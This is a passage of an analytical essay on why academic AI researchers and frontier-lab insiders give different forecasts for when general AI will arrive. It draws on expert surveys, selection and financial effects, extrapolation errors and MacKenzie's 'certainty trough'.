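But worried researchers may have been quiet partly because they really were outnumbered. In the 2022 survey, 36% of NLP researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of the others objected only to the comparison with nuclear war and would have agreed with a weaker statement. Worried researchers were probably right to think they were in the minority, though any who felt alone were mistaken. It should be harder to feel alone now that AI Impacts has published several surveys on the question and more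 than a thousand employees have signed an open letter about the pace of AI.

### Private fear and public restraint

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that many executives and senior researchers at the laboratories express more fear in private than in the press.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that several people from the laboratories backed him within days. Anna Wang of Anthropic, formerly of Google DeepMind, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of survival, and that he expected a great many colleagues across the industry to do the same.

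Coxon is therefore no longer the only source for his claim about his colleagues. But these people were responding to a warning they agreed with, and colleagues who found it exaggerated had less reason to post. Zeteo was also looking for people who had raised the alarm. Wang's "peers" may mostly be the people she talks to, who could well be more worried than the rest of the company.

The replies also express different beliefs. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely he considered literal extinction, but feared AI could go badly in several other ways. Evan Hubinger called Coxon correct, but their timeframes differed. Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for the next ten years.

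The word "could" makes Coxon's claim weaker than it sounds. Anyone who gives extinction a 5% chance believes that AI could kill everyone, and in that sense many published researchers agree with him. Only a few insiders have given probabilities, so it is unclear whether insiders are more afraid than other researchers.

The claim that executives hide their fear is harder to check. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk have all publicly called AI a grave danger, but they may still understate how likely or how near they think the danger is. Outsiders can't tell this from a mild public statement, since someone who isn't afraid would say the same thing.

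### When company forecasts pass for consensus

The opposite complaint is that policymakers mistake AI companies' forecasts for the consensus of researchers. This could happen because the heads of the laboratories are famous and often called AI experts, while a typical conference author has no press office to publicize their views. A legislator who has heard several founders predict general AI within a few years may assume that the field agrees, though published researchers' combined forecast is 2042.

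Coxon's complaint is mainly about danger and this one is about dates, so both could be justified. A legislator who listened only to company leaders might then conclude that experts expect general AI very soon and are fairly calm about it. Published researchers give later dates but are not especially calm, with a median risk estimate of 10%.

Testing the complaint would require asking policymakers what date they think researchers give for general AI. Their answers could be far off. In 2022, NLP researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues held a view about scaling that was prominent in public debate, and legislators, who know far fewer researchers, would probably do no better.

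## Why might researchers underrate fast progress?

Published researchers expect general AI later than laboratory heads do. One explanation is that an academic career makes fast progress hard to see, or unpleasant to admit. Allen Hoskins set out the fullest version of this argument in *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, a 2023 guest post on the writer Alexey Guzey's website. At the time, researchers expected general AI in about forty years, while Silicon Valley expected radical change within ten.

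Hoskins thinks most researchers have staked their careers on methods that the largest models don't use. He says they learned at university to value new ideas over engineering, can't try the newest models, and formed their intuitions when the field moved slowly. He concludes that they would rather say general AI is far off than face losing everything they have worked for.

In the essay, Hoskins attributes motives to thousands of people without data, quoting no researchers and comparing no forecasts. But if he is right, researchers with more to lose and those who work at universities should give later dates. Surveys offer some evidence on both points.

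### Careers and credit

The most capable models of 2023 used the transformer, a neural network design that Google introduced in 2017. Hoskins says most progress since then had come from making transformers larger, training them on better data and tuning them carefully. A researcher who has spent fifteen years combining neural networks with hand-written logic has a reason to hope, and perhaps to believe, that this approach won't lead to general AI. If transformers get there mainly by being made larger, the researcher's work may be a dead end.

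If so, the most invested people should give the latest dates. But in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citations predicted a researcher's forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) tested this again with 289 researchers, most of whom answered in 2019, and found no clear effect of citations, years since a first degree or working at a university.

That is weaker evidence against Hoskins than it sounds. In one of the survey's models, academics expected a wait about 9% longer than other researchers did, but the margin of error runs from roughly 22% shorter to 53% longer. The combined forecast was 2060, 41 years away, so a wait 53% longer would add about 22 years. The survey therefore can't rule out that working at a university has a large effect. Seniority is also a poor measure of what Hoskins has in mind, because a senior expert on neural networks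 gains from the success of transformers.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both moved their forecasts for general AI much earlier after the new language models appeared. This seems to show that eminent academics can change their minds, though the models also vindicated the neural network research on which both had spent their careers. Yann LeCun has a similar background but remains sceptical of language models, which is harder to explain by career interest.

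The title of Hoskins's essay refers to an oddity in the surveys. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents in 2016 expected machines to be able to do a surgeon's job in 31 to 46 years, depending on where they had studied, but an AI researcher's job only in 80 to 124 years. Yet their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which would have to include AI research, was 45 years. In 2023, AI Impacts asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56).

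Self-protection could explain these answers, but so could ignorance of other people's work. People know the hidden difficulties of their own jobs, so surgeons might well put surgery last. Someone who expects automated AI research to lead quickly to the automation of everything else also has a sensible reason to put AI research near the end.

Researchers now discuss the automation of their own work fairly openly, so they don't seem unable to admit that a machine might replace them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants expected AI to take over programming first and eventually whole cycles of research. All but two were comfortable discussing the natural consequence, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, though they differed widely on when it would come and how fast. Playtech reports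 that in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, 26% of researchers said AI could already speed up its own development with little human help, and another 21% expected this within two years.

Hoskins argues that novelty affects what researchers count as progress. Academics build their reputations on new ideas, and training the same design on ten times as much data isn't one. He adds that asking a model to think step by step improved its performance more than years of conference papers had. That is surely an exaggeration, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work in steps. Researchers who regard this as a trick may not change their forecasts because of it.

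In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents thought halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If academics undervalued engineering, they should have credited ideas with most of the progress, though the survey tested this only indirectly.

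So researchers did not exaggerate their own importance, at least when asked about the past. The differences between inputs were modest, though, and unusually many people answered 0% or 100%, so some of them probably misread the question. Researchers can also accept that computing power drove the last decade's progress and still doubt that more of it will produce general AI. About three-quarters of respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey had that doubt.

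Later events don't clearly favor either side of that argument. The 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of experts that reviews the field every five years, states that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power (summarised in Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). Developers have responded partly with models that reason for longer before they answer. If that counts as a new idea, the academics who said scale alone would not be enough were partly right, but if it is more engineering, Hoskins was partly right.

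### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Companies test their systems for months before releasing them, so university researchers have to judge AI by what is already public or by small models they can afford to train. Hoskins thinks they can't forecast the field well without seeing more. The hundred-year study found that a few American and Chinese organisations dominate frontier development, although we can't infer from this how far behind a typical university is in computing power.

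Private progress can surprise outsiders. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would beat professional game testers at every Atari game, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2024. Five or six months after most respondents answered, DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark. People inside DeepMind may have known how close it was, while nearly everyone else had to guess from published papers.

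If researchers underrate progress because they lack access to unreleased models, they should change their minds when a much better model becomes public. Their forecast date for HLMI shifted a lot after ChatGPT's release, which fits this explanation, although any reasonable person might have reacted the same way to such a surprise.

Anthropic's staff and the public gave similar answers about AI's current ability to do scientific research, although lack of access to unreleased models should also make outsiders rate today's AI lower than insiders do. The public differs from academic researchers, but it has even less access to those models than they do.

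A delay of a few months is also short compared with a gap of a decade or more between forecasts. In a little over two years, from 2022 to the end of 2024, the researchers' date for HLMI moved 17 years earlier. At that rate, someone who sees everything six months late would give a date three or four years later than someone who sees it at once. This rough estimate comes from a period of unusually fast change, so the usual effect is probably smaller. Access could therefore explain part of the gap between researchers and the heads of the laboratories, but probably not most of it.

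Researchers also choose whether to work where they would have access to a laboratory's models. Hoskins notes that many academics stay at universities because they want to pick their own questions and put their names on the results. Someone who thinks transformers are about to produce general AI has a stronger reason to give that up and join a company. Academics and laboratory staff could therefore disagree even if both could use the same models.

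### Memories of a slower field

People tend to forecast from their whole experience, and many senior academics began their careers when neural networks barely worked. Someone who saw fifteen slow years followed by five fast ones may still think of AI as a slow field. If so, veterans would expect general AI later than newcomers do.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* seems at first to confirm this strongly. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the gap between its level when they joined and human-level ability it had since closed. Assuming a constant pace, AI Impacts then calculated how long the rest would take.

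| Time in subfield | Answers | Median implied wait, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

(The eight veterans in the last row are also in the row above.)

But much of this difference is simple arithmetic, because researchers who agree on the facts will still make different forecasts if they measure progress from different years. Imagine a subfield that needs to travel 100 miles to reach human level. It covers 10 miles between 1996 and 2011, then 20 miles between 2011 and 2016. A researcher who joined in 1996 has seen it cover 30 miles in 20 years, and at that pace the remaining 70 miles would take about 47 years. One who joined in 2011 has seen it cover 20 miles in five years, and at that pace the same 70 miles would take about 18.

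AI Impacts suggests this explanation as well, along with the possibility that newcomers overrate what they have seen. The sample included eight veterans, so chance may also explain much of the result.

When AI Impacts asked directly for a date in the same survey, seniority made no clear difference. Veterans evidently notice when progress speeds up, rather than just projecting forward the average pace they have seen over their careers. In 2016, 67% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 10% said the first half had been faster.

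Memories of a slow era can't explain the typical survey answer, because most respondents are too new to the field to have them. The median respondent had worked in the area for six years in 2016 and five years in 2023. Someone with five years' experience in 2023 started in 2018, after the transformer was introduced. Hoskins's description may fit the professors who run laboratories, but they are a minority of the people who write conference papers.

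Epoch AI studied a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. It described their views as fairly common within the AI safety community, so their early dates may have more to do with the people they associate with than with their age.

### The cost of a bold forecast

Researchers have good reason for caution, because some of the field's most famous members were once far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

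In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised, and Britain cut most of its support for the field. American military funding also shrank in the 1970s. Funding rose again in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, then fell when these proved costly to maintain. Researchers call the two slumps AI winters.

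Researchers have a reason to name late dates for general AI even if they privately expect early ones. A professor who promises it in five years and is wrong may lose a grant and the respect of colleagues, but wrongly predicting fifty years is less risky because many others will have made the same mistake.

Fear of embarrassment should affect public statements most, since an anonymous answer can't damage anyone's reputation. AI Impacts keeps its respondents' answers confidential, so this fear can't directly explain a date like 2042. Researchers may still have absorbed the field's cautious habits and apply them even in private. If so, those who lived through an AI winter should be the most cautious, but the surveys can't really test this because too few respondents have worked in AI for that long.

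Past surveys are only weak evidence that experts have grown more cautious about when human-level AI will arrive. Zhang and colleagues found 19 surveys on the question, the earliest from 1972. Most of them gave combined dates between 2035 and 2050, while most of those since 2016 gave dates between 2040 and 2070. This shift came just as deep learning took off, but it is probably due in good part to who was answering, since some of the earlier polls drew heavily on people who attended conferences on general AI.

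This kind of caution may also improve forecasts. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and they still underestimated how hard it would be for machines to see, move and use common sense. It is sensible for a researcher to learn from their mistakes and add some years to a first guess, but not to keep the correction the same size after the evidence changes.

### Judging AI by one stubborn problem

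Specialists work on whatever their part of AI still does badly, which may affect how they judge the rest. The economist Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, began asking experts he met at conferences and talks in 2012 how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He recorded their answers in *AI Progress Estimate*.

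The table gives some of the answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The last column is based on the assumption that progress continues at the same pace.

| Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Implied further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 years |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 years |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 years |
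| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 years |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None |

(Constraint satisfaction means finding solutions that obey fixed rules, as in drawing up a timetable.)

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts later calculated a median of 372 years from 2020. Most of those who commented on the pace saw no acceleration at first, but several who answered in 2015 or 2016 did. Henry Kautz, for example, said in 2016 that language had come only 10% of the way, with a noticeable speed-up in the last five years. (AI Impacts' summary still mentions only one expert who saw acceleration, while its own table lists four.)

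The specialists were talking only about their subfields, and it was Hanson who extended their answers to general AI. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that specialists are too gloomy about AI as a whole. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that experts who named a date for human-level AI typically said thirty or forty years. If they had judged the whole field by the difficult part they worked on, they should have said centuries.

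Grace listed several possible reasons for the mismatch. Hanson's small sample might have overrepresented slow subfields, or his conversational method might have encouraged answers like his own. Researchers might expect progress in a few fast subfields to be enough to produce general AI. They might also be too optimistic when asked for a date, as people often are about when they will finish their own projects. In that case, the pessimistic answers about subfields would be more reliable, and the usual surveys would give dates that are too early.

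The mismatch looked much less serious in the larger 2016 survey. Extrapolating from the progress reported in all subfields gave a median wait of 36 years from 2020, which matched the median date people gave directly. Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years of experience, whose answers imply longer waits for the arithmetical reason above.

Respondents who described their area broadly, for instance as "machine learning", gave answers that implied 32 years, compared with 44 for those who named something narrower. Specialists do seem slightly more pessimistic. But the difference is only 12 years, and AI Impacts' figures for the two groups add up to 139 people when only 107 answers went into the calculation, so the comparison should be treated with some caution.

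Whether the specialist is wrong depends on the definition of general AI. HLMI covers every task, so its arrival date depends on the slowest subfield. An expert on robotic hands who doubts that machines will soon match a plumber has the right expertise for that question. The same doubt matters much less if the definition covers only office work. It can also mislead when one general method overtakes many lines of research at once, as language models did with translation, summaries and answering questions.

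### Straight lines and curves

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people usually guess too low when they continue a series of exponentially growing numbers. They add roughly the same amount each time instead of multiplying. Hoskins thinks AI experts make the same mistake about their own field and may be the last to notice explosive progress.

METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete shows how much the error could matter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) puts the doubling time at five to seven months. If the length is now 1.5 hours and doubles every six months, it will be 24 hours in two years. Someone who sees that it grew by 45 minutes in the last six months, and expects the same increase every six months, will predict 4.5 hours.

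LEAP's forecasters did not make this mistake in a short-term forecast. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. Linear growth would have raised it to about 2.4 hours by the end of the year, while doubling every five to seven months would have raised it to between 3.3 and 4.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, though some panelists may already have heard about the new record of just over three hours.

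Over a longer period the experts were much more conservative. Steady doubling would bring the record to eight hours during 2027. Even a straight line from 1.5 hours through their own forecast of 3.4 hours would reach eight hours in 2028, but their median date was 2030. (The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough check.) A habit of extrapolating in straight lines can't explain a date that late, so the experts probably expected progress on this test to slow down.

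Researchers could have good reasons to doubt that fast progress will continue. Many trends that look exponential turn out to be S-curves, which rise ever faster at first and then level off. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* recounts how researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's trend was about to level off. On the day their paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential path, and the essay treats the paper as effectively debunked. The releases were evidence against an imminent plateau. But the first half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so two more points on the trend can't show that it will continue for years.

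People can also underrate progress without misjudging exponential growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results from newer models soon suggested that these forecasts were much too low. A score capped at 100% can't grow exponentially for long, so the experts must have erred in some other way, for example by overestimating how hard the problems were for AI.

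### Researchers who changed their dates

Hoskins predicted that most experts "will simply not update" their forecasts in response to progress from scaling, but the survey results contradict this. By AI Impacts' published calculation, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the same year as his essay. AI Impacts checked whether the four venues it had added explained the change, and found that respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the whole sample.

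A defender of Hoskins could reply that researchers do revise their forecasts, but too little each time. Each new AI Impacts survey has given an earlier date for HLMI than the last. Someone who takes full account of the evidence should be surprised sometimes by fast progress and sometimes by slow, so repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster keeps underreacting.

The shift toward earlier dates is not strong evidence, because there have been only four surveys and one barely differed from the one before. Zhang and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction when they recontacted people from the 2016 survey. Among the 49 people whose answers they could match, the date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though chance could explain the change in so small a group.

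Forecasts for particular tasks raise a different doubt about how researchers update. Between 2016 and 2019, 13 of 18 forecasts for tasks moved earlier. The date by which AI would probably write a bestselling novel went from 2059 to 2034. Yet the combined date for human-level AI hardly changed, at 2058 in the first survey and 2060 in the second. (Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 date, and their new definition was somewhat easier to meet.)

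Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier, but the dates for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between when people expected AI to do particular tasks and when they expected human-level AI.

Researchers therefore seem to form a view of general AI separately from their views of what it would have to do. The 2023 jump may reflect a changed impression of the whole field after ChatGPT more than a new estimate of the work remaining. This counts against Hoskins's account, in which researchers refuse to be impressed by large models. But it also makes the HLMI date harder to defend as a product of detailed technical knowledge.

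### Good reasons to be slow

Even if researchers had every motive Hoskins's essay attributes to them, they could still be right. A dentist who earns money by finding cavities can still be right that a patient has one. To show that a forecast puts general AI too late, a critic needs evidence about AI, not about the forecaster's career.

Researchers also have motives to predict early dates. A field that seems about to change the world attracts students and grants more easily. Sarma and colleagues describe a selection effect that also favors early dates, because doubters avoid the field. Hoskins discusses only the pressures towards late dates, and nobody knows which set of pressures is stronger.

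The simplest alternative to his account is that researchers know about problems outsiders don't see. They watch systems fail every day, including in ways a polished demonstration would hide. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the Cybernews poll, reports that nearly 70% thought superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough, compared with just over half for general AI.

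Progress can also be slower than researchers expect. In the 2016 survey, the milestone they expected AI to reach soonest was mastering new levels of the video game Angry Birds, which they gave a 50% chance of happening by mid-2020. By June 2022, AI still hadn't beaten the best human players. The organisers of the Angry Birds competition suspected that deep learning was badly suited to the game, but Zhang and colleagues also note that perhaps no large company had tried.

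Researchers can know that a problem is unsolved without knowing how long it will take to solve. For instance, a researcher who understands exactly why current models forget things may have no idea whether the solution is two years away or twenty. Knowing about such problems is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure general AI will arrive by 2027, but a much weaker reason to forecast 2042 rather than 2032.

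## Why might insiders and founders overrate fast progress?

People who already expect general AI soon have more reason to apply to a frontier laboratory and to stay there. Most of a laboratory's staff could therefore expect it soon even if working there had taught them nothing about when it will come.

### Who joins a laboratory

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect general AI soon, and that these 200 are five times as likely as the other 800 to join a frontier laboratory.

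| | Researchers | Chance of joining | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect general AI soon | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Don't expect it soon | 800 | 2% | 16 |

Of the 36 recruits, 20 (about 56%) expect general AI soon. That is nearly three times the share among researchers as a whole, though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind. Departures can widen the gap further. If half the doubters and a quarter of the believers leave over the next few years, the share rises to 65%.

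In Anthropic's poll, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Selection alone might explain this gap. If Anthropic hired from the whole adult population, people who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up there as people who don't. But it hires mostly from a much narrower group. If 60% of the people it might realistically employ already expected the discovery, they would have to be only about seven times as likely to end up there as the others. That seems possible for a company with such a strong sense of mission, but nobody has measured that share or that ratio.

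When 1,000 lab employees expect fast progress, and most of them expected it before they joined, their agreement counts as fewer than 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. This selection doesn't make the belief wrong. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2018 because larger models seemed likely to keep improving had good judgement, at least about the next few years.

Selection could also affect what staff think about control. People who consider AI harmless have little reason to join a company that constantly talks about danger, and people who are sure nobody can control AI have reason to stay away, or to resign as Jacob Coxon did. Those who remain would tend to think the danger is real but manageable.

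### Why selection is stronger for founders

Founding a laboratory takes a stronger belief in general AI than accepting a well-paid job at one, because a founder has to stake years of work on the idea and persuade investors to fund it. DeepMind's founders did this when few people took the idea seriously. If believers in the example were 50 times as likely as doubters to try to start a laboratory, 93% of those who tried would be believers. If investors then backed believers three times as often as doubters, believers would make up 97% of the founders who got funding.

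Founders may also be the people whose honest estimates happen to be the earliest. Suppose general AI will arrive in 2045, and 1,000 researchers estimate the date with errors that are as often early as late and have a standard deviation of six years. The ten earliest estimates would average 2029, 16 years too early. If those ten researchers start the companies, the founders' average estimate will be far too early even though the average across all the researchers is about right. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the object's value.

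The example assumes that the researchers are right on average. If they all tend to name dates that are too late, the ten founders could be closest to the truth.

### Shares, investors and recruits

Financial interest can change what people believe as well as what they say, because people find it easier to believe things that would make them rich. An anonymous poll reduces only the effect on what they say. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) gives Anthropic's value as $183 billion in September 2025, when it had about 3,000 employees. That is about $61 million per employee, although outside investors and the founders own much of the company. Such a valuation depends heavily on what AI will be able to do later.

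Companies also need to persuade investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that when facts are scarce, investors, technologists and researchers tell optimistic stories to justify their decisions, and that vague promises survive disappointment because companies can reinterpret them. General AI has no agreed definition, so a founder who promised it by 2026 can later say that the latest model qualifies or that the term was never very useful.

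Investors seem to reward talk about AI. According to CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, businesses with little or no connection to AI adopt the label because it benefits them. This is only indirect evidence about frontier laboratories, which have real products and large revenues.

Recruitment gives founders another reason to name early dates. A researcher with several offers will probably be more attracted to a company that claims to be two years from the most important invention in history than to one that claims to be thirty years away. The claim also appeals most to people who already believe it, which strengthens the selection effect.

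But a founder's interest can also favor a later date. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, once a leading proponent of scaling, said that the age of scaling was over and that the field was back in an age of discovery. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in jsr6720's blog post *AI hype machine*, suggest that he had a motive, because his new company has much less money than OpenAI or Google and has to convince investors that it can compete. A small company has a better chance if progress depends on new ideas than if it depends on scale, which favors the richest company. Sutskever may still have been right. Critics can find a financial motive for an early date or a late one, so a motive alone is weak evidence that a forecast is wrong.

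### A shared view of outsiders

Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, reports that AI optimists in the San Francisco area commonly complain that outsiders don't appreciate advances that look nearly miraculous from inside, and instead believe that progress has stalled or that AI only produces "useless slop". In a workplace where people talk like this, an employee with doubts may seem not to have understood the advances. Colleagues who have watched the same demonstration and discussed it together may also take each other's confidence as support, even though their judgments are not independent.

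*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) traces AI hype partly to the culture of research and development. It cites a study that found AI developers tend to neglect expertise from other fields and often treat those experts as data collectors instead of equal partners. This could make other people's jobs look easy to automate. For example, an engineer who thinks lawyers mostly draft documents will expect AI to replace them sooner than a lawyer would, because the lawyer knows that much of the job is negotiating and calming clients.

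Anthropic, at least, tolerates some public disagreement. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In July 2026 his chief economist, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no sign of mass unemployment in the data and didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. McCrory had found that unemployment in the occupations where people most often use Claude to automate tasks had not worsened relative to unemployment in less exposed occupations.

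IBTimes UK's *Sugarcoating the Risk* presents this as a clash, though it acknowledges that McCrory's analysis doesn't directly refute Amodei. Even if the labor market stayed calm until mid-2027, Amodei's warning would still have nearly three years to come true. The two men's statements differ more in emphasis than in substance, but a company that enforced a single view probably wouldn't have let its chief economist publish this analysis.

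### Forecasting from software

Laboratory staff use AI every day for the work it does best, which is writing software, because a program's results are easy to check. Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task 80% of the time. A programmer with a reliable automatic test can rerun the system whenever it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 99.2%. Someone who needs a contract translated into a language they can't read has no such test and must accept a one in five chance of a bad translation. The same system therefore looks nearly perfect to the programmer and unusable to the person who needs the contract.

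Being able to check answers also helps AI improve. In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor expected rapid gains from letting models reason for longer, though uneven across fields. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024) in *19th December 2024*, they explain that this method suits coding and mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. It should help much less with translation into a language that rarely appears in the training data, because reasoning can't supply idioms the model has never seen.

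Some AI systems also have to fail in the real world before they can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his argument that this limits the speed of progress. Developers of driverless cars or travel-booking agents have to wait for data from actual use, and customers may not want to suffer the mistakes. A coding agent, by contrast, can fail a thousand times overnight in a test environment without harming any customers. People who work with coding agents every day see AI where it improves fastest, and may expect the same pace everywhere.

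Even in software, staff reported limits to what AI could do in 2025. When Anthropic studied 132 of its engineers that August, they said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks to AI, mainly tedious ones, according to Shibu. Some still expected AI to "end up doing everything" in the long run.

Some evidence also suggests that software is not the whole explanation. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic's sales staff closed more deals with AI, and that its legal and recruiting teams became more productive too. According to The Decoder's coverage of Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Claude users expected a similar pace of progress whatever their profession. If working in software made people expect faster progress, programmers should have expected more than other users did. However, all of these users had chosen Claude, so a shared enthusiasm may have hidden any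 such difference.

Experience in a job seems to affect how much of it people think AI can do. According to The New Indian Express, Claude users with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do about ten percentage points less of their work than users in their first year did. Senior jobs may really be harder to automate, but veterans may also notice difficulties that beginners miss. Engineers who predict the automation of other people's professions may miss these difficulties too, because they have little experience in nearly all of those professions.

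### How much weight should insiders' forecasts get?

Narayanan and colleagues think outsiders should give insiders' forecasts less weight. They wrote their essay after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Industry leaders had long said that scaling would continue, and many were now saying something very different, although Narayanan and colleagues saw little new information. They conclude that these leaders are not much better informed than other people and that their interests shape what they say. In the passage Willison quotes, they add that insiders "have a track record" of saying what suits them commercially.

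The usual reply is that insiders know things outsiders don't, such as how a model in training is doing, how much computing power the company has ordered for the next one, and whether the company's research is getting faster. The news reports support this reply, because the laboratories must have known about their problems before journalists did. But this private information was bad news, and the public learned it from newspapers instead of from the companies' leaders. Outsiders therefore have good reason to distrust insiders' public statements, even though insiders' private knowledge is valuable.

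Suppose an outsider sees a 30% chance of general AI within five years, and a chief executive then announces that it will arrive in that time. How much the outsider should discount the announcement depends on how likely the executive would be to make it even if it were false.

| If it will arrive, the executive says so | If it won't, the executive says so anyway | Outsider's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
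| 90% of the time | 80% of the time | 33% |
| 90% of the time | 30% of the time | 56% |

An outsider learns almost nothing when an executive says general AI is coming "soon" if the executive would say so in almost any case. But the executive's financial motive isn't evidence that general AI is far away, so the outsider's estimate should not fall below 30%. An executive who unexpectedly announced a long delay would deserve more attention, because the announcement could cost the company money.

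Narayanan and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against founders' public promises but weaker against anonymous answers from staff, who have less to gain from any single answer. Narayanan and Kapoor have also written a sceptical book about AI, so their reputations could suffer if progress turns out to be fast, though they probably have less at stake than a founder who owns shares.

### The certainty trough

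Being close to a technology can also produce doubt. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) found that the engineers who worked on the guidance systems had more doubts about the missiles' accuracy than committed users did. These users were officers and officials who relied on the official accuracy figures without producing them. Opponents of the missile program, such as supporters of crewed bombers, had the most doubts. The engineers knew how many assumptions lay behind the figures. For instance, nobody had fired an American missile along its wartime route over the Arctic, so they had to infer its accuracy from tests on other routes.

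Uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from it. It is fairly high among the engineers, who are closest, lower among committed users, and higher again among opponents, who are furthest away. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the certainty trough.

If AI followed this pattern, the people who train models would be less sure of fast progress than the investors, sales staff and business customers who depend on those models. Researchers whose methods compete with large language models would doubt it most, and Yann LeCun fits that description well.

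Anthropic's staff don't seem to fit the first. They expect faster progress than regular AI users do, and those users expect faster progress than people who have never tried AI, so confidence is highest inside the laboratory. But Anthropic hasn't published its poll results by role. If the people who train Claude had more doubts than their colleagues in sales, the combined figure would hide the difference. MacKenzie also studied confidence in what a weapon could already do, not in future progress, and an engineer can distrust today's model while still expecting a much better one next year.

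The pattern may fit views on controllability better. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, sounds less confident than Amodei, who runs the company. MacKenzie would predict this difference, but two people can't establish a pattern. Samuel Marks also has the impression that senior employees worry more than junior ones, which would count against the pattern if seniority takes people further from technical work.

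The pattern also may not hold for every technology. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them, and concluded that modelers are sometimes worse than some users at spotting the faults in their own models. She also found it hard to say who was a producer and who was a user. The two roles are very hard to separate at an AI laboratory, where a researcher may use Claude all day to write the code that trains the next Claude. Such a person could have both a builder's doubts and a keen user's confidence.

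### People with nothing to sell

Some people outside the laboratories also expect fast progress, which suggests that money and laboratory culture may not be the main causes of early forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, who spent most of his career at a university and now runs a nonprofit, thinks human-level AI could be only a few years away, though his range extends to a couple of decades. Superforecasters expected AI to master long software tasks sooner than LEAP's experts did, but their middle year for general AI was 2047. These forecasts are much better evidence that AI is moving fast than they are for a founder's date of 2027.

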